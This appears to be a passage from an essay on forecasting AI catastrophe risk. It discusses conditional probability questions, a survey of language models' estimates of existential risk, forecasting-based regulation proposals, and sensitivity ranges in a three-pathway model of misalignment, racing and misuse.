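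The most useful number is the risk after the removal, and the simplest way to get it is to ask forecasters for it. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach to a narrower risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It also asked how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities, and if governments or companies adopted certain safeguards. Forecasters could likewise estimate the risk of catastrophe as things stand, and then the risk if a treaty ended runtime search in all general-purpose systems by a given year. The question should describe the treaty as something that people bring about, so that forecasters don't picture a world that was already safer.

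By contrast, asking for the main cause gives very little information about how much risk would remain if a cause were removed. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median estimate was 10%. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options, although the prompt acknowledged that causes can interact. On average, 88% of a model's answers named loss of control over AI, 10% an AI race, and almost none malicious use.

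These results are percentages of answers, so the 88% for loss of control doesn't mean that it accounts for 88% of the risk. If every model assigned 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to malicious use, every answer would be loss of control. In the three-pathway model, a forecaster who had to choose between misalignment and misuse would always choose misalignment, even though misuse alone keeps the surviving fraction at or above 42%. Kauk also cautions that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, so they aren't independent evidence about the risk.

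A forecast is easier to check if it includes the probabilities behind it. For the three-pathway model, these are the chance of a race and the chances of misalignment and misuse with and without a race, each before and after the removal. A reader who disagrees with one of them can change it and recalculate the total. In its 2026 survey on major AI risks, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked for estimates of the risk at different speeds of AI progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed 10% of the world's population.

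*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes building such conditions into regulation. An outside agency would run AI forecasting systems with access to the code and research notes of leading AI companies. These systems would estimate the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster if a company releases a model, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Because each forecast would name the event, the condition and the period, people could later check how accurate some of the forecasts were. Such checks might be possible for forecasts of smaller steps toward extinction, though not for forecasts of extinction itself.

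Conditional probabilities also describe overlap more clearly than a correlation coefficient does. In the three-pathway model, misalignment is present in about 16% of misuse catastrophes, compared with 12.5% of all futures. A forecaster can think about these percentages directly, whereas many correlations that sound reasonable are impossible. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, so the correlation between them must be between −0.34 and 0.83. Entering −1 into the standard formula would give a negative probability that both events happen.

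Finally, forecasters should give a range. Suppose one starts from the case where misalignment disappears and 42% of the risk survives, but is unsure about three of the inputs. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Uncertain input | Range of the input | Surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment that remains | None to a quarter | 42% to 56% |
| Change in misuse | Half to one and a half times as likely | 21% to 63% |
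| Chance of a race | 30% to 80% | 33% to 54% |

With these ranges, the effect on misuse matters most, so more research would help most there. If all three inputs were at their lowest, 17% of the risk would survive, and if all three were at their highest, almost 100% would. The range is this wide even though every developer gives up search in all of these cases. A forecaster who reported only the 42% would hide most of their uncertainty.

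A range like this still depends on the structure of the model, so it helps to try more than one structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends comparing models built on different assumptions, and notes that the same measure may be best in all of them even when their estimates of the risk differ. For example, if the mixed catastrophes had needed both misalignment and misuse, removing misalignment would leave 35% of the risk instead of 42%. But in both versions, removing misalignment prevents the most catastrophes, followed by removing racing and then misuse.
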